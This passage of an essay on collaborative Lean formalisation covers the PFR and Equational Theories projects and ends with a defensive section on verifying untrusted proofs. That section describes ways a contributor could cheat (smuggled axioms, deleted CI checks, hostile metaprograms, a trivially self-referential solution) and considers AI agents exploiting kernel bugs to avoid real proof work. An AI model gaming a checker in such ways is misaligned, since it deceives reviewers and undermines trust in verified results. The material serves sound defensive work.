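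In *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?* (2023), Tao estimated that he had written only about 5% of the code. He spent most of his time on the blueprint and on coordinating people. At one point tasks were disappearing so quickly that he had to rush to keep the blueprint, the list and the Lean stubs up to date. Mistakes in this bookkeeping could block other people. For example, the blueprint marked conditional independence as defined although it had not been, which held up several tasks until Tao wrote the definition.

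Tao was encouraged that a mathematician could lead such a project without being a skilled Lean programmer. But a proof checker helps least with the organiser's work. During the project, Tao (2023) observed that changes to the blueprint needed much more human review than a proof that replaced a `sorry`, for which automatic checks handled most of the review. For larger projects, he recommended separate groups for the blueprint, the Lean proofs and administration. He thought a fourth group could write tactics, small programs that find routine steps of a proof. Heather Macbeth had written a tactic for PFR that proves quantities are finite.

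The participants mostly agreed on what had worked. Many had proved lemmas without understanding the whole argument or knowing the field. Degenne praised the CI scripts, because without them someone could change one file and unknowingly break ten others. Tao admitted breaking the build several times by using his administrator rights to bypass those checks.

The steps that looked obvious on paper took longest, especially facts about independent random variables. The formalization turned up only small errors in the paper, such as a lemma that lacked the hypothesis that x + x = 0. Buzzard suggested a GitHub page for every lemma, where people could claim it and see its status. The Equational Theories Project later automated the claiming process.

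Massot doubted that other projects could match this speed. He wrote that someone as famous as Tao could immediately attract 15 people, but most organisers could not. A project on a special case of Fermat's Last Theorem finished at about the same time but had progressed much more slowly. He also noted that at least 2,000 mathematics papers had appeared during the three weeks it took to formalize this one. The project was open to anyone, but Utensil Song, who worked on the blueprint software, added that many of Mathlib's experts had joined, so difficulties that might stall another team had not lasted long.

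AI played a small part in the project. Tao used GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types. Tao (2023) reported that after he had formalized a quantity called I₁, he could describe a similar quantity I₂ in English and Copilot would often produce the right Lean code. People chose the lemmas and worked out how to prove them.

### The later phases

After 5 December, the volunteers worked toward a version of the theorem for the integers. They had to revise the definition of entropy, which had covered only variables with values in a finite set. *Outstanding tasks, version 8.0* (2023) reports that on 17 December the revised definition allowed values in an infinite set, such as the integers, as long as the variable takes only finitely many of them. This was the third of the four levels Tao had listed in his opening message. Contributors also formalized an argument by Jyun-Jie Liao that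 lowers the exponent in the theorem from 12 to 11.

Two new papers led to a third phase, which Tao described in *New PFR papers* (2024). In one, Liao lowered the exponent to 9. In the other, the four original authors extended the theorem to m-torsion groups, where the sum of m copies of any element is 0. F₂ⁿ is the case m = 2. For the second paper, Tao prepared a blueprint with 46 definitions, lemmas and theorems, according to *New PFR bounds, outstanding tasks V1* (2024).

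Gouëzel proved the version with exponent 9 in November 2024, in a little over two weeks. In *Outstanding tasks for PFR III, version 3.0* (2024), he explains that he could copy lemmas from the earlier proof, change the statements slightly and repair the proofs where Lean reported errors. Tao had found the same when the exponent fell from 12 to 11. When someone changes a constant, Lean identifies the steps that fail, so they don't have to reread every step that might depend on it, as they would on paper.

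When Gouëzel had Lean list the axioms behind his new theorem, he found that it depended on `sorry`. All the project's other main theorems did too. While reorganising the code, Dillies had left a `sorry` in a basic lemma, thinking it would make an easy exercise for someone. The automatic checks allowed it because unfinished lemmas were a normal part of the project. Gouëzel had to find it by hand, but then fixed it easily.

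The m-torsion extension took much longer. Two contributors who had claimed a lemma by November 2024 gave it up in May 2025 because they were too busy. *Outstanding tasks for PFR III, version 4.0* (2025) listed 17 tasks for this extension, and Tao took on all but one. The first took him about four hours and the second one hour. The second was three lines long in the blueprint and about 25 in Lean. By then Copilot could fill in dozens of similar lines, with a few errors, once he had written one example by hand, but it did much worse without an example.

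Gouëzel supplied the last proof on 30 July 2025, more than 14 months after Tao posted the blueprint for this extension. Dividing the proof into tasks had worked again, but this time without a large group of volunteers to share them.

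## Settling 22 million questions with many contributors: the Equational Theories Project

Tao's next project, the Equational Theories Project, began on 25 September 2024 and set out to answer millions of small questions that nobody had worked out. The idea came from a July 2023 post on the website MathOverflow, in which a user asked whether any law lies between the associative law and the law that makes all products equal. Tao asked the same kind of question about thousands of laws at once and let contributors choose their methods.

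### Magmas, laws and implications

A magma is a set with an operation ◇ that combines any two of its elements into an element of the same set. The operation doesn't have to meet any other condition. The whole numbers with addition form a magma, and so does a multiplication table filled in at random.

An equational law is an equation between two expressions built from variables and ◇. A magma satisfies the law if the equation holds no matter which elements replace the variables. The project gave every law a number. For example, the commutative law x ◇ y = y ◇ x is E43, and the associative law x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z is E4512.

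Law A implies law B if every magma that satisfies A also satisfies B. One can prove an implication by deriving B from A, or refute it by finding a single magma that satisfies A but not B. For example, the commutative law does not imply the associative law. If x ◇ y is the average of the numbers x and y, the operation is commutative, but (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 4 = 2 while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 4) = 1.

The project covered every law that uses ◇ at most four times. A law with three operations has five places for variables. There are 14 ways to arrange the brackets and the equals sign, and 52 ways to choose which places share a variable, which makes 728 laws. Swapping the two sides of an equation gives an equivalent law, so only half of these, 364, are different. Similar counts for zero, one, two and four operations give 2, 5, 39 and 4,284 laws, for a total of 4,694. Asking whether each law implies each of the others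 gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

### Why Lean had to check only about 600,000 results

Many of the answers follow from others because implication is transitive, meaning that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. For example, 1,496of the laws hold only in magmas with a single element. Each of these laws implies all the others, which makes 2,236,520 implications. Contributors can establish all of them with only 1,496 proofs by arranging the laws in a loop and proving that each one implies the next.

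One refutation can yield others in a similar way. Suppose a magma satisfies A but not C. If A implies B, the magma also satisfies B, so B does not imply C.

Duality roughly halves the remaining work. Reversing every product turns a law into its mirror image, and every magma has a mirror image too. For example, x = x ◇ y implies x = x ◇ (y ◇ x), so x = y ◇ x implies x = (x ◇ y) ◇ x without further proof.

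With these shortcuts, contributors had to formalize only 10,657 implications and 586,925 refutations. Programs outside Lean derive the other 21.4 million answers from them. Bolan and colleagues explain that Lean could not have compiled a separate theorem for every pair in a reasonable time. They think one could in principle prove the whole map inside Lean, but nobody had done so when they wrote their report. A bug in the outside programs could therefore produce a wrong answer that Lean's kernel never checks. For any pair, readers can look up which Lean theorems the answer depends on and check the remaining steps themselves.

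Including the 4,694 cases in which a law implies itself, 8,178,279 implications are true and 13,855,357 are false. About 86% of the true ones start from a law that holds only in one-element magmas. Such a law implies every law, because one-element magmas satisfy them all.

### A refutation that anyone can check

Law E1286 is x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y). Does it imply E3, the law x = x ◇ x? The numbers from 0 to 10 settle the question. Let x ◇ y be x + 7y modulo 11, which means the remainder of x + 7y after division by 11. Working outwards from the innermost brackets of E1286 gives:

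```text
x ◇ y                          =   x +  7y
(x ◇ y) ◇ x                    =  8x +  7y
((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y              =  8x + 14y
y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y)        = 56x + 99y
```

Since 56 leaves remainder 1 and 99 leaves remainder 0, the last line equals x, and the magma satisfies E1286. But 1 ◇ 1 = 1 + 7 = 8, so it does not satisfy E3.

The same refutation takes four lines in Lean:

```lean
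example : ∃ op : Fin 11 → Fin 11 → Fin 11,
    (∀ x y : Fin 11, x = op y (op (op (op x y) x) y)) ∧
    ¬ (∀ x : Fin 11, x = op x x) :=
  ⟨fun x y => x + 7 * y, by decide +kernel⟩
```

`Fin 11` is the set of integers from 0 to 10 with arithmetic modulo 11. The last line makes the kernel try every case, which means 121 pairs for E1286 and 11 numbers for E3.

A stranger who submits this refutation does not have to explain where the numbers 11, 1 and 7 came from, because anyone can repeat the arithmetic. But the two equations must still be the intended laws. The project used a custom Lean command to turn a list of the laws into the definitions that the proofs used, so contributors could refer to a law by its number.

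### Proving the true implications

Contributors did most of this work with automated theorem provers (ATPs), conventional programs that search for a proof without a language model. They mainly used Vampire and Prover9, which assume that the desired conclusion is false and combine equations until they reach a contradiction.

For example, Vampire proved that E999 implies E86:

```text
E999:  x = y ◇ ((z ◇ w) ◇ (y ◇ x))
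E86:   x = y ◇ (z ◇ (y ◇ x))
```

By E999, every element x equals y ◇ (something), so any element u can be written as z ◇ w for some z and w. Replacing z ◇ w with u in E999 gives x = y ◇ (u ◇ (y ◇ x)), which is E86 with a different letter. Vampire reached the same result by assuming that E86 fails for three particular elements and combining E999 with itself.

ATPs are large programs and may contain bugs, so the project checked their proofs in Lean. Contributors wrote Lean versions of Vampire's basic steps, and a script turned each Vampire proof into a Lean file. If Vampire or the script made a mistake, the file would not compile. This was the least elegant way to connect an ATP to Lean, but it was quick to set up, and other contributors didn't need to install anything.

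By 4 October, nine days after the launch, contributors had formalized enough proofs to establish every true implication. Prover9, with its default settings, later proved everything that each law implies in at most a second per law, except for four laws that took longer.

### Refuting the false ones

The false implications took more than six months, although most of them were easy. A magma that satisfies 100 of the laws and violates the other 4,594 refutes 459,400 implications at once. Contributors searched all 4.3 billion multiplication tables with two to four elements by computer, which took 165 hours of processor time, and 524 of these tables were enough to refute 13,632,566 implications. Bolan and colleagues give this as 96.3% of the false implications, but the totals in their paper give 98.4%.

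The same search for five elements was impractical. There are about 3 × 10¹⁷ tables, and even accounting for every symmetry, checking them at the same speed would have taken thousands of years of processor time. Random tables of this size rarely helped, because they satisfied few laws. Contributors had more success with formulas such as x ◇ y = ax + by modulo a prime p, the type used against E1286 above. Substituting the formula into a law gives equations for a and b, and a program can quickly test many values of a, b and p.

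ATPs also searched for finite counterexamples, but the results depended heavily on how people set up the search. Contributors at first refuted one implication, from E1518 to E47, with a theoretically constructed magma of 232 elements. The smallest counterexamples have only 15 elements. Given just the two laws as input, the model finder Mace4 searched size 11 for more than seven hours without finishing. After contributors added a few consequences of E1518 to the input, it finished that size in under a second.

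Some refutations need an infinite magma. One example is that E1117 does not imply E2441:

```text
E1117:  x = y ◇ ((y ◇ (x ◇ z)) ◇ z)
E2441:  x = (x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ x)) ◇ x
```

On the integers, the operation x ◇ y = 2x − ⌊y/2⌋ satisfies E1117 but not E2441, because the right-hand side of E2441 is 0 when x = 1.

No finite magma can do the same. Under E1117, multiplying x by z on the right, then by y on the left, then by z on the right and then by y on the left gives x again. The last step, multiplication by y on the left, can therefore produce every element. In a finite set, an operation that produces every element can't send two elements to the same place, so it is reversible. A similar argument shows that multiplication by z on the right is reversible too. The cycle can therefore begin one step later and still return to its starting point. Setting y and z both equal to x then gives E2441.

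### Building an infinite table one entry at a time

Contributors built many infinite magmas with what they called greedy constructions. They started with a few entries of a multiplication table that violated the target law, then showed that they could keep filling in empty entries forever without violating the law they wanted the magma to satisfy.

Four entries in the table for ◇ are enough to violate E4380, the law x ◇ (x ◇ x) = (x ◇ x) ◇ x, without conflicting with E73, the law x = y ◇ (y ◇ (x ◇ y)). The entries are 0 ◇ 0 = 1, 0 ◇ 1 = 2, 0 ◇ 2 = 0 and 1 ◇ 0 = 3, which give 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 0) = 2 but (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 0 = 3.

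To fill an empty entry a ◇ b, one adds a new element c and sets a ◇ b = c. If b already equals d ◇ a for some d, then E73 requires a ◇ c = d, so one fills in that entry too.

E73 could require two different values for the same entry. If x ◇ y and z ◇ y were both equal to w for different x and z, then y ◇ (y ◇ w) would have to equal both x and z. The construction therefore needs an extra rule that forbids this. Another rule, that x ◇ y never equals y, removes some awkward cases. Whoever proposes the construction must then prove that each new entry preserves all the rules. After infinitely many steps, the table is complete and satisfies E73 but not E4380.

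People often overlooked special cases in these proofs. ATPs and Lean revealed gaps in arguments that contributors had thought were correct, and some rules needed major revision. Contributors also used ATPs to choose rules. A proposed rule was no use if an ATP could show that it implied the target law.

About two dozen refutations needed constructions of their own. The hardest was showing that E1729, x = (y ◇ y) ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y), does not imply E817, x = x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ x)). This took several months and a combination of methods, and several contributors wrote just over 4,000 lines of Lean for it. By 21 November 2024 the project had at least an informal argument for every refutation. The last formal proof followed on 14 April 2025.

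Later work has automated more of this. If an automated theorem prover derives everything it can from one law and the negation of another without reaching a contradiction, there must be a counterexample to the first law implying the second, possibly an infinite one. *Case Study* (2026) reports running a prover on the project's questions and finding 304 refutations that the prover could obtain only in this way. At least 196 of them have no finite counterexample.

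### From a proposed task to a merged proof

With more than fifty contributors, the organisers replaced Tao's hand-kept task lists with a system on GitHub that automated much of the work. A contribution went through five steps:

1. An organiser opened a task on GitHub, often after a discussion on Zulip.
2. A contributor claimed the task in a comment, and a script made sure that nobody else could claim it at the same time.
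3. The contributor did the work and opened a pull request linked to the task.
4. Reviewers read the pull request, while CI compiled the project and ran extra checks on the proofs.
5. A maintainer merged the change, which completed the task.

Scripts moved each task between the columns of a public board as it went through these steps. Contributors could return a task at any point. The automation gave the organisers more time to help contributors and review their work, and the organisers could step in when something went wrong. The Fermat's Last Theorem project later adopted the same system.

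### Dashboards in place of a blueprint

The organisers couldn't write a blueprint in advance because nobody had proofs to put in it. They knew all 22 million questions, but not the answers, which ideas would settle them or what lemmas those ideas would need. Contributors usually made progress by finding a method that settled a whole group of questions, and rarely worked through them one by one.

Contributors therefore needed to know which implications were still unresolved. They tagged each Lean theorem that proved or refuted an implication, and a program collected the results. If someone had an informal argument but no Lean proof yet, they could record the result as a conjecture. Others then knew that the answer still had to be formalized, and could look for new ideas on other implications.

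The project's website presented these data through four tools:

- The dashboard counted how many implications contributors had proved, conjectured or not yet settled.
- Equation Explorer listed what a chosen law implies, what implies it and which laws are equivalent to it.
- Graphiti drew parts of the map as a diagram.
- Finite Magma Explorer tested a multiplication table against all the laws. If the table refuted an open implication, the tool told the user and explained how to submit the result.

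CI updated the data after every change to the code. Someone who did not know Lean could find an open question on the website, try a table and post a link to the result, which others could check immediately.

The blueprint became a record of the methods people had found, but it still worked as a plan for individual hard cases. For E1729, contributors revised the blueprint and the Lean code together several times until both were complete.

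### Language models and a neural network in 2024–2025

Publicly available language models were much less useful to the project than automated theorem provers, although some participants had initially hoped the models would write many of the proofs. Copilot completed lines of Lean code, and other models helped to write the visualisation tools. In one case, ChatGPT guessed a set of rules for simplifying expressions under the law x ◇ y = x ◇ ((y ◇ y) ◇ z). Contributors verified the guess, and it settled every implication that starts from that law. On most of the hard cases, the models suggested nothing people had not already thought of.

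Contributors also trained a small neural network to predict the yes-or-no answer for a pair of laws from their text. After training on 60% of the pairs, the network correctly predicted 99.7% of the answers in a separate test set, compared with about 63% for always answering "no". With only 0.1% of the pairs for training, its accuracy was still 92.2%. When the contributors replaced the answers with random ones as a control, accuracy fell to 50%.

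An accuracy of 99.7% means about 66,000 wrong answers among 22 million, and the output doesn't show which ones are wrong. The test also excluded the 362 hardest questions, which were still open when the contributors collected the training data in October 2024. The network gives no derivation or counterexample that Lean could check. It could still save time in a larger project by suggesting whether an ATP should first look for a proof or a counterexample. If the prediction is wrong, the search fails and someone tries the other direction.

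### What later AI systems have done with the material

The finished map became a source of test questions for AI. In March 2026 Tao announced a competition in *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. He organised it with Damek Davis of the University of Pennsylvania and the SAIR Foundation. In Stage 1, which closed on 20 April, entrants had to answer true or false to whether one law implies another. One entrant's account, *Birkhoff in 8.7 KB*, describes a public set of 1,000 ordinary problems, half of them true, and three smaller sets of hard ones. The even split matters because always answering "false" would score 63% on the full map.

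The organisers could grade these answers only because the project had already worked out the correct ones. In Stage 2, entrants must also supply a proof or a counterexample. Lean checks these, according to *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, SAIR's description of the Stage 2 judging program. This grading would also work for questions that nobody has answered. The rules allow infinite counterexamples, as *Rózsa* (2026) notes, so an entrant can earn credit for refutations like that of E2441 above.

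Other researchers have moved on to laws with five operations, of which there are 57,882. The project had identified 96 of these that hold in no finite magma with more than one element, but nobody knew whether each holds in an infinite one. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026) presents a program that found an infinite magma for 28 of them. Each magma is defined by a short list of rules that determines every entry of an infinite table, and comes with a proof that the rules never conflict. The paper also cites an evaluation called ALPS, in which the strongest language model tested solved none of the problems that required constructing a magma.

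Language models did much more in a related project on semigroups, which are magmas that satisfy the associative law. Araújo, Hůla and colleagues asked in *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra* which semigroups have a finite basis, a finite list of laws from which all the semigroup's other laws follow. AI agents proposed the lists, wrote the proofs and ran every build, and Lean checked the results. The project settled the question for all 17,282 semigroups with at most six elements, four of which have no finite basis. People chose the targets, approved changes and restarted stalled agents, using about 1,100 prompts over three months. A smaller follow-up, *Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4* (2026), used the Equational Theories Project's code for turning Vampire proofs into Lean.

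### The last open question

When contributors restricted the questions to finite magmas, they found at least 820 additional implications, for reasons like the one that links E1117 to E2441. They could not settle whether E677 implies E255 for finite magmas, or the mirror image of that question:

```text
E677:  x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y))
E255:  x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x
```

A greedy construction shows that E677 does not imply E255 in general, but such constructions always produce infinite magmas. Contributors suspect that a finite counterexample exists too. They have obtained several false proofs of the implication from ATPs because they had written the question incorrectly in the ATP's input language.

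Tao (2024) opened a discussion of the problem in *FINITE* on 5 December. Two days later, Jose Brox posted a Prover9 proof that the implication holds if right multiplication is reversible as well as left multiplication. Tao asked for a version that people could understand, and Matthew Bolan extracted the main idea within an hour. Tao then shortened the argument and found that it needed only a much weaker assumption: for every x, some y satisfies y ◇ x = x.

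The argument uses left cancellation, which holds in every finite magma satisfying E677. Suppose y ◇ x = x. Then E677 becomes x = y ◇ (x ◇ (x ◇ y)). Since x is also y ◇ x, cancelling y gives x = x ◇ (x ◇ y). Setting y equal to x in E677 gives x = x ◇ (x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ x)). Equating these two expressions for x and cancelling x twice gives y = (x ◇ x) ◇ x. Multiplying by x on the right then gives E255, since y ◇ x = x.

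A counterexample therefore needs an element x for which no y satisfies y ◇ x = x. In such a magma, multiplication by x on the right must send two different elements to the same element. Finite magmas that satisfy E677 and have this property are hard to find. In February 2026 David Renshaw reported that he and George Tsoukalas, with some help from AI, had constructed six with between 55 and 176 elements. Bruno Le Floch had already found the one with 55 elements. None of the six refuted E255.

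The question was still open in March 2026, according to *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws* (2026), and no solution seems to have appeared since.

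## Checking a contribution from an author nobody trusts

A trusted statement file specifies what contributors must prove. The project must then check whether a contribution proves it, without relying on anything the contributor says. In early October 2024, about ten days after the Equational Theories Project began, Tao suggested that its participants look for weaknesses in the project as an attacker would ("red team" it). He had in mind malfunctioning AI as well as mischievous people.

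*Authorship, Security, and Red Teaming Project vulnerabil...* (Srinivas and Tao, 2024), a discussion that also included several others, was mostly about the tools and review process around the kernel. Srinivas wrote that if the kernel has no bugs, compiling the project and running external checkers should in theory be enough. In practice, a security flaw at GitHub, a mistake in the CI scripts or a careless review could still let a false result in. Some pull requests added more than 100,000 lines, and Srinivas could be sure only that the project included and compiled them.

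Lean's developers have since built tools for most of these problems. Together with the Equational Theories Project's own practice, they give a procedure of seven steps, each of which removes an assumption:

| Step | Assumption it removes |
|---|---|
| Build the contribution in a sandbox | The code is safe to run |
| Confirm that the build includes every file | Lean has checked everything in the repository |
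| Reject `sorry` and extra axioms | The proof assumes nothing new |
| Replay the proof in a clean kernel | The contributor's code did not interfere with Lean |
| Compare the statement with a trusted copy | The theorem is the one the project asked for |
| Recheck with an independent checker | The official kernel has no faults |
| Protect the CI scripts | The other checks really ran |

### Building the code and finding every file

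Lean is a programming language, so compiling a file can run programs that its author put there. This line prints a message during compilation:

```lean
#eval IO.println "This program is running on your computer."
```

Metaprograms are programs that generate proofs or definitions during compilation. Most are useful, including the tactics that find routine proof steps, but a hostile one could delete the reviewer's files or change the project's trusted statements. A sandbox limits the damage by letting the program write to only a few places on the machine. Buzzard took this precaution before trying to compile Claude's Fermat code, according to the Xena post.

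A successful build may still leave some files unchecked. Lean normally compiles only the files that the project's main file imports, directly or through other files. A file that isn't imported can contain errors, or no real proof at all, and CI will still pass. Srinivas gave this as an example of a mistake a maintainer could easily make. Daniel Weber proposed a CI check that every file is imported somewhere, a check Mathlib already had. Eric Wieser suggested telling the build tool to compile every file in the project's folder, imported or not.

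### Looking for hidden assumptions

A contributor can make any theorem compile by assuming it:

```lean
axiom shortcut : 1 = 2

theorem one_eq_two : 1 = 2 := shortcut

#print axioms one_eq_two
-- 'one_eq_two' depends on axioms: [shortcut]
```

The `#print axioms` command traces a proof back through every lemma it uses and lists the axioms it depends on. The list includes `sorryAx`, the assumption behind `sorry`, if the proof is unfinished. A script can therefore reject any theorem whose list contains anything other than the three standard axioms. These are `propext`, which makes two statements equal if each implies the other; `Quot.sound`, which lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal; and `Classical.choice`, which picks an element from any non-empty type.

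The Equational Theories Project had a check for extra axioms by the time of the discussion. It also banned `native_decide`, a tactic that proves a statement by running a compiled program. In the refutation of the implication from E1286 to E3, the kernel checked every case. With `native_decide`, Lean would have compiled the same test, run it and accepted the answer. This is much faster, but the result depends on Lean's compiler, which is far larger than the kernel. Lean records this dependence as an extra axiom, so the axiom check also finds it.

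### Replaying the proof

The list of axioms comes from the same Lean process that just ran the contributor's metaprograms. A metaprogram could have tampered with that process's memory or stored a theorem without sending it to the kernel. Lean also has a debugging option that skips the kernel. The Equational Theories Project therefore ran lean4checker, which opens the compiled files in a new process and sends their contents through the kernel again.

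A fault that Patrick Hulin found in July 2026, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, shows why the kernel has to run in a new process. A malicious metaprogram could use the fault to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if both ran in the same process. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), this gave attackers no new power, because a metaprogram running in the kernel's process already had more direct ways to cheat. Comparator runs the two in separate processes, so the fault did not affect it.

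Replaying the proof in the same kernel will not reveal a fault in that kernel. To catch one, the project needs a separately written checker. The Equational Theories Project used lean4lean, which Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean. A false theorem then has to pass both checks, though the second check helps less if the two programs share code or ideas.

### Protecting the checks

A pull request can change any file in the repository, including the CI scripts that determine whether it passes. If a contributor deletes the axiom check and adds an axiom in the same pull request, every remaining check may succeed. Srinivas wanted the project to look out for suspicious changes, especially to CI. A proof checker cannot detect these changes, so a maintainer has to read every change to the scripts. The organisers can also keep the scripts where contributors have no permission to edit them.

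GitHub itself could still run the wrong script or display the wrong result. People can reduce this risk by downloading the project and repeating the checks on their own computers.

The participants also discussed what to do with the work of a banned contributor, a case Tao hoped would never arise. His first thought was to remove the work if that took little or moderate effort. If large parts of the project depended on it, the organisers would keep it and explain why.

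### How comparator works

The Lean FRO developed comparator for the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a series of competitions on the website Kaggle that needed a reliable way to judge Lean proofs by language models. It combines most of the seven steps in one program. The user describes the task in a short settings file. For the Fermat statement file shown earlier, it could look like this:

```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
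  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["fermat"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

Given the trusted Challenge file and the contributor's Solution file, the program does the following, according to its documentation, Lean's *Comparator*:

1. It compiles each file in a sandbox that can read the whole file system but can write to little besides the project's build folder.
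2. It exports the results as plain data, also in a sandbox. Comparator avoids loading Lean's compiled files because Lean copies them straight into memory, where a specially made file could attack comparator itself.
3. It checks that the theorem has the same statement in both exports, and that every definition behind the statement is the same too.
4. It checks the axioms on which the proof depends.
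5. It sends the exported solution through Lean's kernel. If `enable_nanoda` is on, it also uses nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

Comparing the definitions catches a Solution file that keeps the text of Fermat's theorem but makes the theorem trivial by, for example, changing the meaning of `^`.

Its guarantee depends on six stated assumptions:

1. The user controls or trusts the Challenge file, everything it imports and the build settings.
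2. The user has not already compiled the Solution file, or any other suspicious file, which might have altered the Challenge file.
3. The sandbox program, landrun, and the export program are installed where comparator can find them.
4. Landrun works correctly, and the solution does not escape from it.
5. Lean's kernel is correct or, with nanoda switched on, at least one of the two kernels is.
6. Comparator does not run under an account with special privileges.

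The second assumption is easy to violate by accident, because opening a contribution in a Lean editor, even for a quick look, runs its metaprograms. The fourth assumption has also needed attention. Landrun had a known weakness, and Lean's instructions included a way to block that weakness until a new version of Linux fixed the cause.

Comparator can also handle a challenge that leaves a definition for the solver to fill in, but this makes cheating easier. Suppose organisers do not know whether `FermatClaim` is true and ask contributors to find out:

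```lean
-- Challenge
def Answer : Prop := sorry
theorem settle : FermatClaim ↔ Answer := sorry

-- Solution
def Answer : Prop := FermatClaim
theorem settle : FermatClaim ↔ Answer := Iff.rfl
```

The organisers want `Answer` to be either `True` or `False`. The solution instead defines it as the claim itself and proves that the claim is equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts this because the proof is valid and the name and type of `Answer` match the challenge. The documentation therefore requires another check, possibly by a person, whenever a challenge leaves a definition open.

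### Checkers that come with Lean

In 2024 a project had to find these tools and connect them itself. Lean has included several of them since October 2026, as Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Lean 4.35.0 introduced the command `lake check`, which exports the whole project and rechecks it with leanchecker, a program that contains little besides the official kernel. Both steps run in a sandbox unless the user turns it off with `--inadvisably-no-sandbox`.

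The command `lake check --paranoid` also runs four other kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. It adds a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted, where the ordinary version might silently give a wrong answer. Comparing the statements still requires comparator, which has a separate command in Lean 4.36.0, `lake comparator`.

### A false proof that passed two kernels

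On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and it passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda.

The disproof was wrong. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a statement that has no valid proof and implies every other statement. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report, and Joachim Breitner, a developer at the Lean FRO, reviewed it before they merged it.

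Two unrelated faults had allowed the proof through. The official kernel omitted one check, and the old version of nanoda omitted another. Jeremy Chen had already reported the fault in nanoda, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report, so people using the current version had some protection. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that models had become good enough to find faults like these.

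Lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel because Carneiro had ported that part from the official code. Running both would therefore not have revealed the fault, even though they are separate programs in different languages. Carneiro was also proving lean4lean correct, but the proof did not yet cover the faulty part. De Moura expects that finishing the proof would have exposed the mistake.

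Some Lean users proposed restricting metaprograms so that nobody could send a bad proof to the kernel. De Moura called this misguided, because an attacker can also bypass Lean's front end by writing compiled files directly. The kernel has to reject a bad proof however it gets there.

### Whether independent checkers are worth their cost

Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, drew a different conclusion from the false proof. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he points out that an independent checker needs a proof object, a full record of the deduction, which takes up a lot of memory. Isabelle doesn't need to keep one, because other code can create a theorem only by calling the rules of logic in its kernel, which is a protected module.

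Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. He compares proof objects to a spare car that someone tows everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find when the first car breaks down that the spare doesn't work either.

Paulson also argues that systems with proof objects tend to have larger kernels, and so more code that could contain mistakes. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, which specify all the ways to build an object. For example, a natural number is either 0 or one more than another natural number. The July fault was in the code for a complicated form of these types. Isabelle constructs such types from simpler principles outside the kernel, so a mistake in the construction cannot lead to a false theorem. For people who care most about soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4, which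 have very small kernels.

De Moura published his postmortem two days later. It contains evidence against Paulson's objection, though it does not mention him. After the false proof appeared, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel. It found several, and nanoda caught them all. De Moura also stresses that the Collatz proof needed two different faults in two programs. He concludes that independent checking still works, provided people keep both programs up to date. The Lean FRO now tracks new versions of nanoda daily and runs it by default on its comparator website.

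These faults came from a deliberate search, so they do not show how often a second checker would catch a false theorem in a real project. Paulson's point about the size of the kernel is also still valid, and Lean's developers are working on simpler kernels. But exported proof objects also let a reviewer check an untrusted author's proof without running any of the author's code. In a system that keeps no such record, rechecking the proof means rerunning the author's proof script.

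AI agents might also look for such faults on their own to avoid the work of writing a proof. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. The apparent exceptions he has seen were publicity stunts. The Lean Language Reference still classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious" and recommends always checking them with comparator. The next model could behave differently, and the recommended checks work whether or not the author meant to cheat.

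### More kernels, and one with a proof

The developers responded partly by encouraging people to write more kernels. In November 2026, Lean's Kernel Arena, a public testing site, compared 36 checkers, including programs in Rust, Haskell, COBOL and TeX. The tests included 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel classified them all correctly, while a checker written in Fortran accepted six of the invalid proofs. The tests can cover only the kinds of mistake the test writers have thought of, so a perfect score does not prove a checker is correct.

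Breitner wanted a checker with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false theorem. At the end of July he instead asked Claude for a modified nanoda that would use set theory to justify each step it took. This version could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow, and he gave it up after a few weeks.

The eventual result was con-leche, a kernel written in Lean. Claude wrote the program and proved it consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof translates Lean into set theory, so that every type becomes a set and every object of that type becomes a member of the set. A theorem's statement is also a type, and its proofs are the objects. `False` becomes the empty set, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False`, because that proof would have to be a member of the empty set.

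This proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking procedure that could let a false theorem through. It also answers doubts about Lean's logic, which more kernels with the same logic could not settle. The verified kernel is still fast. De Moura reports that it can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

The consistency proof still assumes that the set theory it uses is free of contradictions. It also relies on the official kernel, which checked it and which con-leche is supposed to back up, although people can recheck the proof with other kernels. The proof doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program, or the runtime, the supporting code for tasks such as arithmetic with large numbers.

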